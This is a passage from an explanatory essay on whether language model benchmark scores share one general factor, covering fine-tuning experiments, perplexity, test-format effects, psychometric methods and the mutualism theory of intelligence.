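The result also withstands some obvious objections. When Zhang and colleagues treated two models as tied unless their scores differed significantly, average tau still rose from 0.58 to 0.77. In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt used the same fine-tuning settings for every model, and tau rose from 0.51 to 0.74. Showing each model five worked examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, raised tau only to 0.61. A few examples can show a model what kind of answer to give, but they prepare it much less than fine-tuning on thousands of examples does.

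### Is one factor left?

The first principal component explained 70% of the variance before fine-tuning and 86% afterwards. Among the 26 Qwen models, from Alibaba, it rose from 74% to 93%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the table of scores is "essentially rank one", meaning that one number per model is nearly enough to reconstruct it. They call this number the model's potential, and suggest that the smaller components in other studies may reflect how much each model had trained for particular tasks.

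However, if the 24 benchmarks are scaled equally, the second component's 7% of the variance equals that of about 1.7 benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues kept any factor that explained more variance than a single task contributes, so by their rule this component would count as a second dimension.

The agreement also depends heavily on which models are in the sample.

| Models compared | Tau before fine-tuning | Tau after fine-tuning | First component after fine-tuning |
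|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 86% |
| Qwen | 0.57 | 0.79 | 93% |
| Gemma | 0.43 | 0.77 | 92% |
| Llama | 0.51 | 0.65 | 90% |
| Pythia | 0.25 | 0.88 | 89% |
| Yi | 0.25 | 0.30 | 67% |
| 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 | Not reported |
| 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 | Not reported |

After fine-tuning, the benchmarks ranked the eight Pythia models in almost the same order, but their rankings of the seven Yi models still agreed only weakly. The Pythia models had the same amount of training text but range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, so the largest used about 170 times as much compute as the smallest. The Yi models differ in compute by less than a factor of two, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the weak agreement.

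Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a tau of 0.28 means that two benchmarks put 64% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because models of the same size tend to have similar scores, so small errors can change their order. But the single factor in the full sample must be due in large part to its mix of tiny and medium-sized models.

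The experiment may also remove real differences in ability. If one model was trained on far more medical text than the others and has more medical knowledge as a result, fine-tuning every model on up to 50,000 medical exam questions would shrink its lead, just as it would shrink a lead that came from practising the question format. The 600,000 mathematics problems in the earlier study probably taught the models some mathematics too. Specialised abilities are real, but a procedure that evens out specialised training will tend to leave only general differences between models.

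The results for individual benchmarks don't support a separate mathematical ability, though this is a small test with only two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA. After the same preparation, agreement between the two rose from 0.55 to 0.84, which is higher than the average agreement between mathematics and any other category. But MathQA agreed just as well with CommonsenseQA (0.85), and GSM8K nearly as well with a set of medical entrance exam questions (0.82).

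The choice of benchmarks may also have helped. All but two ask the model to choose between given answers. Zhang and colleagues left out seven benchmarks that require written answers, partly because they were too hard for the smallest models. They dropped five more because over 20% of the models did not improve with fine-tuning, so the remaining benchmarks are ones where fine-tuning works. They also dropped a paraphrase-recognition test because its ranking of the models before fine-tuning correlated negatively with almost all the others, which they attribute to an odd prompt. Leaving it out probably made the rankings before fine-tuning appear to agree more, but we don't know whether equal preparation would have made this test's ranking agree with the rest.

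### What a base model's predictions reveal

Fine-tuning all the models in the same way could itself create agreement between the benchmarks, because any models that respond better to the procedure would do well on all 24. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with a measure taken before fine-tuning.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is closely related to the pretraining loss. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles, abstracts of scientific papers and questions from a technical forum, all from 2025, after the release of every model in the study. They then ranked the models by how well they predicted this text. (They left out the Gemma models, whose perplexity their software measured unreliably.)

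For base models, this ranking agreed with the later benchmark rankings at an average tau of 0.78. This means that, of two base models, the one that predicted new text better had about an 89% chance of also scoring higher on a given benchmark after both had trained for it. For instruction-tuned models, the average tau was only 0.51, which fits Burnell and colleagues' finding that such models tend to reason better but predict text less well.

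The prediction test involved no fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't have created the whole pattern. The finding also fits Pachocki's view that prediction is the general ability. But larger models predict text better and are probably easier to fine-tune, so in a sample with such a range of sizes, perplexity could be a proxy for size.

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared models of the same size in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* They made 50 versions of a model with 1 billion parameters, pretraining each on another 100 billion tokens but varying the text and the training goal. They then fine-tuned the versions on common sense, answering from documents and answering from memory. Across all 1,225 pairs, the version with lower perplexity scored higher after fine-tuning only 33 to 38% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

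This doesn't refute the result for the 61 models, because the 50 versions differed in an unusual way: some had learned to predict the next word and others to fill in gaps in a passage. Ordinary perplexity gives better scores to versions trained the first way, though the second can be good preparation for fine-tuning. By measuring how well each version filled gaps, Zeng and colleagues picked the winner 61 to 70% of the time. Still, among models of the same size, one that predicts text well clearly doesn't always score high after fine-tuning.

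### Ability, compute or ease of fine-tuning

The "potential" that Zhang and colleagues describe could therefore be a general ability that unequal preparation had obscured. It could also be compute, which is closely correlated with the first component. In the study of 56 models, compute explained about 99% of the variance in MMLU scores after equal preparation, across a very wide range of model sizes. Or it could be ease of fine-tuning, if some networks learn more than others from the same examples.

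*No Second Run* treats ease of fine-tuning as a property that researchers can measure separately. *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tunes different base models on the same material from one domain and records how many points each gains for every tenfold increase in the amount. In the simplest case, model m's score after D examples would be

score = a_m + k_m log₁₀ D

where a_m reflects where the model starts and k_m how fast it learns. Suppose one model has an a of 40 and a k of 5, and another has an a of 30 and a k of 10. After 100 examples both score 50. After 10,000 examples the first scores 60 and the second 70. Train-before-test records one score per model at the end of training, so it can't separate the two numbers.

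Some evidence suggests that ease of fine-tuning carries over between tasks. Zeng and colleagues trained a program to predict which of two same-sized versions of a model would do better after fine-tuning. A program trained on the results for one kind of task was usually almost as accurate on the others, within two or three percent of a program trained on the task being predicted. All 50 versions had the same size and the same amount of extra training, so compute can't explain this. The training goal might explain it, if learning to fill in gaps makes a network more adaptable whatever the task.

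In very small models, fine-tuning can even hide differences from pre-training. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) fine-tuned models with 16 million parameters whose perplexities clearly differed. Their scores after fine-tuning were very close together and in a different order from their perplexities, even with 99.9% less fine-tuning data. This is a reason for caution about the smallest of the 61 models, though none of them was that small.

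In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied larger models and open-ended tasks. Across 16 base models with 4 billion to a trillion parameters, ordinary multiple-choice scores were only weakly related to how well the instruction-tuned versions later answered medical questions in their own words. The researchers predicted this much better, with correlations above 0.90, by showing each base model two answers, one of which broke several rules of a good answer, and checking whether it preferred the better one.

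Different models had the most potential in different domains. DeepSeek-V3.1 led in following instructions and in medicine, Kimi-K2 in creative writing, and GLM-4.5 in law and finance. Even so, the published scores for the four domains correlate at between 0.80 and 0.94 across the 16 models, with an average of 0.88. Different models can lead in different domains despite a strong common factor, because the best models have similar scores and a small specialised advantage can decide first place. But the four tests share a format, and some small models scored well below the 50% they would get by guessing, so trouble with the format may account for part of the correlation.

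### Preparing models on the test questions

Many benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of a substitute can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

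Their alternative uses reinforcement learning in two stages. A model first practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it what a response should look like. It then practises on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers. It produces 32 responses to each question, and the algorithm rewards those that match the most common answer. To check that the models weren't just fitting those particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, where they did almost equally well.

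The single known answer is important because without it, one model on a medical benchmark learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, since agreeing with itself was enough to earn the reward. The method also isn't suitable for programming, where correct programs can look quite different from one another.

With this preparation, the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91. This result covers only one pair of related benchmarks, but it shows that the increase in agreement doesn't depend on one style of fine-tuning or a particular set of examples.

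Wang and Heckel also compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. In published results, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. Most of that lead disappeared after all the models, including the original, received the two-stage preparation. Wang and Heckel attribute much of the reported progress to familiarity with the task. But their preparation resembles the training that many of those versions had already received, so the original model may have caught up by learning to reason better.

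One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. It had been trained on answers from a much stronger model, so additional training can evidently produce an advantage in math that equal preparation doesn't remove.

Researchers could find out whether potential is a general ability by testing the prepared models on subjects they were not trained on, as suggested earlier. Zhang and colleagues tested each of their 1,464 model copies only on the benchmark it was trained for. The closest existing evidence is from Spiesberger and colleagues, who found that training a model on one benchmark mostly failed to improve its scores even on similar ones.

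## Question formats and test-taking skill

Nearly all the tests in the fine-tuning experiment were multiple-choice. Tests that share a format could correlate even if their subjects have nothing in common. Correlation that comes from the testing method rather than the abilities tested is called common method variance.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect correlations that come from a shared test method. Researchers measure several abilities, or traits, by several methods each and put the correlations in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Two measures of the same ability should correlate strongly even when their methods differ, and more strongly than measures of different abilities do. Measures of different abilities shouldn't correlate much more strongly when they share a method than when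 they don't.

Suppose that many models take a mathematics test and a history test, each in a multiple-choice and a written version. A model's rescaled score on any of the four is

x = aT + bM + e

where T is its ability in the subject, M is its skill with the format and e is error. Let ability account for 60% of the variance (a² = 0.6) and format skill for 20% (b² = 0.2). If ability and format skill are unrelated, the correlation between two of the tests is

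r = 0.6 r_T + 0.2 r_M

Here r_T is the correlation between the two abilities and r_M is the correlation between the two format skills. r_T equals 1 when the tests measure the same ability, and r_M equals 1 when they use the same format. If mathematical and historical ability correlate at 0.5 and the two format skills don't correlate, the matrix looks like this.

| | History, multiple-choice | Mathematics, written | History, written |
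|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, multiple-choice | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| History, multiple-choice | | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics, written | | | 0.50 |

Mathematics and history scores correlate at 0.30 when the two tests use different formats and at 0.50 when they use the same one, so sharing a format adds 0.20. An analyst who had only the multiple-choice versions couldn't tell how much of the 0.50 came from the shared format.

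Testing two subjects in different formats can also lower the correlation between them. Without any format effect, ability would account for 75% of the remaining variance (0.6/0.8), and the two subjects would correlate at 0.375 instead of 0.30.

The comparison doesn't measure any skill that the two formats share. Suppose mathematics and history scores correlate at 0.50 when both tests use the same format, and format skill contributes 0.20 of that. If skill with options and skill with written answers correlate at 0.5, the correlation between mathematics and history across formats is 0.40. Sharing a format then appears to add only 0.10, half of what format skill contributes.

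### How a format could affect many scores

The options in a multiple-choice question can contain clues to the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. A model that used such clues would score higher on many tests at once, though models don't necessarily use them when they can read the question. A preference for one letter lowers scores across tests. If a model that would otherwise score 80% on four-option questions picked A regardless on a fifth of them, it would score about 69%, whether the subject was law or physics.

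Benchmarks share a need for models to follow an output format, because a program extracts and marks the answers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tested 53 models. On a benchmark about matching brackets, Llama 2 70B gave no answer that the program could mark. On another benchmark, the prompt asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, and 47 models got none of those 52 right. On every test that uses strict marking, it lowers the scores of models that explain themselves before answering. But the two-word questions hurt nearly all the models equally, so they lowered scores without changing the correlations much.

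Step-by-step prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which helps most on problems with several steps. Some recent models reason first regardless of the prompt, so an instruction to reply with only a letter puts the other models at a disadvantage on every test that includes it. This could make those tests correlate. The same study asked for a short written solution on GSM8K but only a letter on most multiple-choice tests, so its benchmarks also differ in how much reasoning they let models write out.

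When another model grades the answers, its preferences can affect every benchmark it marks. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) divides a score into parts due to the system being tested, the question, the judge and their combinations. One part is a judge's tendency to favour a particular system, and adding questions doesn't reduce it. Suppose the luck of the questions has a variance of 400 per question and the judge's favouritism has a variance of 4. With 100 questions, luck adds 4 to the variance of the average score, and with 10,000 it adds only 0.04, but favouritism adds 4 either way. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar point about scoring methods in general, which is that only averaging over several of them reduces their effect.

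### The same questions in another form

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's score. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) and *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2022) showed that results depend on which worked examples a prompt includes and in what order. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reviews later work and concludes that scores depend on the response format and how answers are marked, as well as on the content.

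Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a hard set of science questions, with the answer options removed. They used only questions that people had judged to make sense without options and to have a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The models answered in their own words, and another model checked each response against the correct answer.

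Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the rankings changed too. Small chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to rise. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, while WizardLM and Llama 4 Scout had large drops on GPQA-Diamond. A format can make two tests correlate only if the same models benefit from it on both. The rise of the chat models fits that, but the models with large drops differed between the two benchmarks, which suggests that some of the effect is specific to each benchmark.

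*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), a smaller study, found less disruption. It gave six chatbots the same 150 news questions, once with five answer options and once without. Average accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to 70 or 71% without them, depending on the grader, but the study reports that its comparisons between the chatbots still held. With only six chatbots, the order could easily stay the same even if question format had a moderate effect.

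The comparison of older and newer models described earlier is the best sign that question format can affect scores on several tests at once. The newer models had a clear lead on two benchmarks only when the questions had lettered options. In a sample that mixes the two generations, this difference alone would make scores on lettered tests correlate.

### Separating ability from method

Personality questionnaires most directly separate the trait being measured from the effects of the measurement method. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compares the answers of 56 language models and 20,993 people to a 300-item questionnaire. Some items are reversed, so an anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool".

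Let θ be a test-taker's trait level and b their tendency to choose high numbers regardless of the item, both measured from the middle of the scale. The average answer is then θ + b on ordinary items and −θ + b on reversed ones. If θ and b are uncorrelated, the covariance of these two averages is the variance of b minus the variance of θ. The averages therefore correlate negatively if test-takers differ more in the trait than in the response habit, and positively if the reverse is true.

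Across the five personality traits, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for models. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90% of the variation between models to response habits, compared with 9 to 16% between people. These habits were weaker in proprietary models than in open ones, but still stronger than in people. Response habits distort ability tests less, because choosing the same answer every time earns few marks. But the result shows that a common factor can be very misleading when every item is scored in the same direction.

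*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* comes closest to applying Campbell and Fiske's design to AI benchmarks. Its best-crossed comparison covers social bias, where several benchmarks each score gender and race separately. Correlations between different kinds of bias on the same benchmark were on average 0.72 higher than correlations between the same kind on different benchmarks, so these scores depend far more on the benchmark than on the kind of bias being tested.

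In the same study, the researchers also predicted the correlation between pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks (refusal means declining harmful requests) from whether the two shared a subject and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for subject. When the researchers sorted the formats into just two groups, tests graded by another model and all other tests, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for subject fell to about zero.

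This is weaker evidence of method variance than it looks, because subject and format are hard to separate. Another model grades almost all the refusal tests and none of the reasoning tests, so an apparent effect of the grader could be an effect of refusal. One refusal test uses multiple choice, and it grouped with the other multiple-choice tests. But it correlated at 0.50 with a multiple-choice test of law-school logic and at 0.51 with a reasoning test that requires written answers, so the shared format can't fully explain the grouping. Among tests with fixed right answers, multiple-choice and written tests didn't form clearly separate groups.

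Psychologists also check tests for measurement invariance. *Position* (2025) calls a test invariant if test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to. A multiple-choice test would fail this check if newer models outscored equally able older models because the newer ones were more familiar with the format.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran a related check on translated questions, with about 100 models as test-takers. One of their equations gives the probability of a right answer as

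P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On arithmetic problems in 11 languages, the difficulties in one language correlated at about 0.48 with those in another on average, but the discriminations correlated at only about 0.10. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into halves, the estimates within a language agreed well, so noise is an unlikely explanation. The questions that best reveal ability in English are therefore often different from those that do so in Swahili. Much of this may average out over a whole benchmark, and the study didn't measure how translation affects correlations between subjects.

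### What the general factor leaves over

Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, looked for shared variance that a general factor doesn't explain. He analysed both versions of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, each with six tests, using 3,792 models from the first and 1,543 from the second. One factor had positive loadings on all the tests but didn't reproduce their correlations well, so he added residual correlations between some pairs of tests, as Ilić and Gignac had done.

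If sharing a format matters, residual correlations should tend to be positive between tests with the same format but not between tests with different formats. Federiakin describes all the leaderboard questions as multiple-choice, but GSM8K in the first version and MATH and IFEval (instruction following) in the second require written answers. The results below for the second version use scores corrected for guessing.

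| Pair of tests | Formats | Residual correlation | Change in overall correlation | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, TruthfulQA | Both multiple-choice | −0.56 | −0.15 | Content |
| MMLU, GSM8K | Different | +0.40 | +0.11 | Content |
| BIG-Bench Hard, MuSR | Both multiple-choice | +0.23 | +0.05 | Either |
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro | Both multiple-choice | +0.18 | +0.04 | Either |
| IFEval, MuSR | Different | −0.11 | −0.07 | Either |
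| GPQA, MuSR | Both multiple-choice | +0.10 | +0.06 | Possibly method |

The fourth column is the residual correlation multiplied by √(u_1 u_2), where each u is the share of a test's variance that the factor leaves unexplained. For GPQA and MuSR these shares are 0.60 and 0.73, so the overall correlation changes by 0.10 × √(0.60 × 0.73), or 0.06.

The two residuals from the first version are the opposite of what a format effect would produce. HellaSwag and TruthfulQA share a format, but their residual is negative. Federiakin suggests that the common sense HellaSwag rewards can conflict with the accuracy TruthfulQA tests, because TruthfulQA's questions play on popular misconceptions. MMLU and GSM8K differ in format but have a positive residual, and both contain mathematics.

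All four residuals from the second version have the sign we would expect from a format effect, though most have a good alternative explanation. BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR both require reasoning in several steps, while GPQA and MMLU-Pro both require expert knowledge. Developers may also tune some models for strict obedience and others for open-ended reasoning, which would make IFEval and MuSR scores diverge. GPQA and MuSR have less in common, since GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions and MuSR of puzzles set in long stories. Correcting for guessing reduced their residual correlation from 0.22 to 0.10, so at least part of it seems to come from the scoring.

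Residuals can't show a format effect that the general factor has absorbed. Most of the tests in both versions are multiple-choice, so a general skill at choosing among options would mainly raise the loadings on that factor. Comparing correlations within and across formats is more informative. In the first version, Federiakin's estimates imply an average correlation of 0.78 among the five multiple-choice tests and 0.68 between those tests and GSM8K. In the second, the averages are 0.61 among the four multiple-choice tests and 0.44 between those tests and the two written tests.

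If the format caused all of these gaps, sharing multiple choice would add 0.10 to 0.17 to the correlation between two tests, and most of the correlation would remain without it. The real effect may be smaller, because the written tests also differ in content. MATH and IFEval both require written answers but correlate at only about 0.34, so a common skill at written answers doesn't seem to raise correlations much.

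*SimBA* (Subramani, Gomez and Diab, 2025) compared whole collections of tests. For each pair of tests in a collection, it fitted straight lines and simple curves to predict one set of scores from the other, and counted the pair as unrelated if the best fit explained less than half the variance. Only 7.7% of pairs were unrelated in MMLU, where every test has the same format, compared with 37.5% in HELM and 61.6% in BIG-bench Lite, which both mix formats. Sharing a format may contribute to the difference, but the collections also differ in content and in the models tested.

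### Correlations between very different tests

Defenders of a broader explanation can point to correlations between tests that have almost no format in common. Scores on competition mathematics with written answers correlate with scores on multiple-choice exams, and Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's results on agent tasks from ordinary benchmarks. Nearly all the benchmarks in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection correlated positively with its first component, including those for web search and coding, where a model has to find a web page or repair a program rather than choose from lettered options.

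The fine-tuning experiment is also hard to reconcile with a large effect of format, because the correlations rose even though every model had practised each test's format.

These arguments work best against narrow effects, such as skill with lettered options. Agent tasks and exams both still require a model to understand written instructions and produce output that a checking program accepts. Whether to count that as ability or as an effect of the test method depends on what the test is for. An employer would consider following instructions part of the job, while a researcher measuring how much chemistry a model has learned would consider it interference.

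No study has yet measured the total share of the correlation between AI benchmarks that comes from test method. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for language models, with paraphrasing and translation among the methods. To measure it, researchers would need to write questions on several subjects, put each question in several formats, and give all the versions to a large and varied set of models. Written answers would also need more than one grader, because a single grader's preferences would otherwise count as ability.

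## Mutualism: skills that help one another grow

Abilities might also become correlated as they develop. A child with a large vocabulary understands more of a history book and learns new words from it, which make the next book easier. If many abilities help one another like this, people who become good at one will tend to be good at the others, even if the abilities started out unrelated and the tests have no content or format in common.

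In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) used a mathematical model from ecology to express the idea that skills help one another grow, which they call mutualism. Suppose biologists surveyed many lakes and found that those with cleaner water also had more fish and more kinds of plants. They would more likely suspect that the parts of the ecosystem support one another than look for one hidden quality that makes a lake good.

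### The growth equation

Each ability grows according to

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i/K_i

Here x_i is the level of ability i, dx_i/dt is how fast it is growing, and a_i sets the pace. K_i is the level the ability would reach without help from the others. Van der Maas and colleagues think this level depends mainly on biological limits, such as the size and speed of the relevant parts of the brain. The first term gives an S-shaped curve. Growth starts slowly, is fastest when x_i is half of K_i, and stops at K_i. The second term adds the help from all the other abilities, where M_ij is how strongly ability j helps ability i. Pace, limits and starting levels differ from person to person, but the values of M_ij are the same for everyone.

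Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing it by a_i x_i and multiplying by K_i leaves

x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

so each ability settles at its own limit plus the help it receives. For all the abilities at once, this is x = K + Mx, or (I − M)x = K, where I is the identity matrix (the matrix version of the number 1). Therefore

x = (I − M)^−1 K

Starting levels and pace don't appear in the formula, so they affect how quickly people reach their final levels but not what those levels are. The formula holds only if the helping effects are fairly weak, because strong ones would make the abilities grow without limit.

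Take two abilities that help each other with a strength of 0.3. Then x_1 = K_1 + 0.3x_2 and x_2 = K_2 + 0.3x_1, which gives

x_1 = (K_1 + 0.3K_2)/0.91

x_2 = (K_2 + 0.3K_1)/0.91

Someone whose limits are both 10 reaches 14.3 on each ability. If their first limit is 12 instead, they reach 16.5 on the first ability and 14.9 on the second, so a higher limit on one ability raises both.

Suppose the two limits are unrelated across people and have the same variance, v. We can leave out the division by 0.91 because it doesn't affect the correlation. The covariance of the two abilities is then 0.3v + 0.3v = 0.6v, and each ability has a variance of (1 + 0.3²)v = 1.09v. Their correlation is 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55, even though they have no common cause.

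### Many weak effects

The effects don't need to be as large as 0.3, because many weak ones can produce similar correlations. Two abilities that help each other with a strength of 0.05 correlate at only 0.10. With 16 abilities that all help one another at that strength, the formula gives a correlation of 0.51 between any two, because each ability also benefits when the others help one another. When van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with these values, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the scores well. The result changed little when they made some of the effects zero or slightly negative. These findings matter because, as van der Maas and colleagues noted in 2017, practice in one ability often helps others only weakly, and mainly the closely related ones.

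The model can also produce narrower factors. In another simulation, the 16 abilities formed four groups, with effects of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. The equilibrium formula then gives correlations of about 0.25 between abilities in the same group and 0.13 between abilities in different groups. Factor analysis found the four groups, with a general factor above them.

People who score high on that general factor need not share any particular strength. One person may have an unusually high limit for memory, another for language, and a third may have no low limits. Van der Maas and colleagues contrast this with Spearman's theory, in which people with similar general scores have a similar amount of the same thing.

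A high loading is also harder to interpret under mutualism. The researchers simulated one case in which the sixteenth ability strongly helped all the others, and another in which it received the most help. In both cases, it had the highest loading on the general factor. The high loading of mathematics in Ilić and Gignac's study could therefore mean that mathematics helps with other tasks, as they suggested, or that it benefits from everything else a model learns.

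### Tests of the theory in people

Test scores from the first three years of life hardly predict scores at age 18, while scores from late childhood predict them well. The growth equation explains this, because early scores depend on where skills start and how fast they grow, and final scores depend on the skills' limits and how much they help one another. But van der Maas and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a common cause with the same growth curve, so the pattern doesn't favour mutualism over a common cause.

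A better test is whether people who are ahead in one ability later gain more in another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, mentioned earlier, looked for this in 784 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 563 took the tests twice. (The figures below come from the original version of the paper, which had one more participant.) The tests were defining words and completing visual patterns. The main equation was

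change in reasoning = β × first reasoning score + γ × first vocabulary score

with a matching equation for vocabulary. β is usually negative, because high scorers have less room to improve. γ measures the help from the other ability.

The researchers compared three theories. In the first, one general ability determined both scores each time. In investment theory, people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, so reasoning helps vocabulary but not the reverse. In mutualism, reasoning and vocabulary help each other. A measure of misfit was 30.1 for the general ability, 26.3 for investment and 0.1 for mutualism. Mutualism had one more adjustable number than the others, but it still fit clearly better after a penalty for that.

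The effects were small. Initial vocabulary accounted for 4.1% of the variance in reasoning gains, and initial reasoning for 2.1% of the variance in vocabulary gains. There was also little growth to explain, since the average reasoning score rose from 29.0 to 29.6 out of 35. The version with a general ability was also very simple, because there were only two tests. Later, three rounds of testing with 227 children aged 6 to 8 gave the same result, with stronger helping effects than in the older group.

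The main objection concerns regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be less extreme the next time. Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, reanalysed the vocabulary and reasoning data and argued that this tendency could make the two skills appear to help each other grow. If two people have the same reasoning score but one has a much larger vocabulary, that person probably reasons better than the score indicates and had a bad day, because the two abilities correlate. Their reasoning score will tend to rise on the second test even if neither person's ability has changed.

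The size of this effect depends on how stable the scores are. Suppose vocabulary and reasoning correlate at 0.5, and each test correlates at 0.7 with itself when people retake it. A vocabulary score one standard deviation higher then predicts an extra gain in reasoning of 0.5 × (1 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.5²), or 0.20 standard deviations, even if neither ability helps the other. If the retest correlation is 0.9, the false gain is only 0.07.

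The same dispute continued in 2026 over a study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren, which reported that reasoning and associative learning (forming connections between pieces of information) help each other. In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five statistical models. One suggested that associative learning increased later reasoning, two suggested effects in the opposite direction, and a fourth showed no effect. The fifth, which included no direct effects between the two abilities, fitted well. Observational studies like these can't show that one ability helps another, however many times researchers test people.

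Mutualism also predicts that the general factor gets stronger in childhood as the helping effects accumulate. Gilles Gignac, who also co-wrote the study of language models, tested this in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2014), using omega hierarchical to measure the factor's strength in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. Omega rose only slightly up to about age 10, and much or all of that rise seemed to come from the age groups taking different numbers of tests, which affects omega as described earlier.

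*Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) found a similar result in 17,979 American children. The children took up to seven rounds of tests between the start of kindergarten and fifth grade, covering mathematics, reading, science, working memory and switching between rules. Loadings on the general factor stayed about the same, while most loadings on narrower abilities rose.

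Defenders of mutualism can reply that the general factor forms before the age at which these studies begin. In one of the 2006 simulations, which used effects of 0.065 instead of 0.05, the factor was already strong before average ability had risen much. But I don't find that simulation very reassuring, because the equilibrium formula gives a correlation of 0.99 between 16 abilities with effects of 0.065, about twice as high as between human tests, and effects of 0.067 would make the abilities grow forever. The theory would need a different pattern of effects to fit both the early general factor and the moderate correlations in adults.

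### Networks and factors can fit the same scores

Mutualism led psychologists to develop network models of intelligence, which represent each test as a point and each direct relationship between two tests as a link. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* explains that the links can be few, weak or one-way, since abilities can also affect one another indirectly.

*The Wiring of Intelligence* (Savi and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to individual facts and procedures, describing intelligence as a growing network in which they become linked as a person learns. It extends a model from physics in which linked points share the same state, so a person tends to have acquired either both of two linked pieces of knowledge or neither. The extended model produces the hierarchy of narrow and general factors as well as positive correlations between tests. It can also explain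 the Matthew effect, in which those who start ahead pull further ahead.

To estimate the links, researchers often use partial correlations that control for all the other tests, as *The Effects of Using Partial or Uncorrected Correlation Matrices* explains. If n tests all correlate at r, the partial correlation between any two of them is

r/(1 + (n − 2)r)

For 12 tests that correlate at 0.73, the average in Ilić and Gignac's study, the link between each pair of tests has a strength of 0.73/8.3, or about 0.09. An analyst could therefore describe these correlations either as one factor with loadings of 0.85 or as a network of 66 links of that strength. Both descriptions reproduce the correlations exactly.

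Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, proved a similar equivalence for individual questions that people get right or wrong. Score each answer as +1 or −1 and let s be the sum of someone's answers. In the simplest network model, the probability of a set of answers includes a factor like e^(s²/2). Squaring the sum multiplies every answer by every other one, so answers that agree make each other more likely. But for a normally distributed variable θ with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1,

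e^(s²/2) = average of e^(θs) over all values of θ

The right side has no square. For any fixed θ, the expression is a product with one term for each answer, so the answers are independent of one another. θ therefore behaves exactly like a hidden ability that causes all the answers. Kruis and Maris show that a third mechanism, selecting cases by an outcome that all the variables influence, can also give the same probabilities.

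Networks with several clusters of strongly linked points correspond to models with several factors. *Exploratory graph analysis* therefore estimates the number of factors by counting clusters.

### How training on one task changes another

Training a neural network on task A moves every parameter a small step against A's gradient, g_A, which lists how fast the error on A would rise if each parameter increased. If the step size is η, the error on another task, B, changes by approximately

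−η (g_A · g_B)

The dot in the brackets means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the products. Training on A also improves B if the total is positive, and makes B worse if it is negative.

Imagine a network with two parameters and three tasks, with these gradients.

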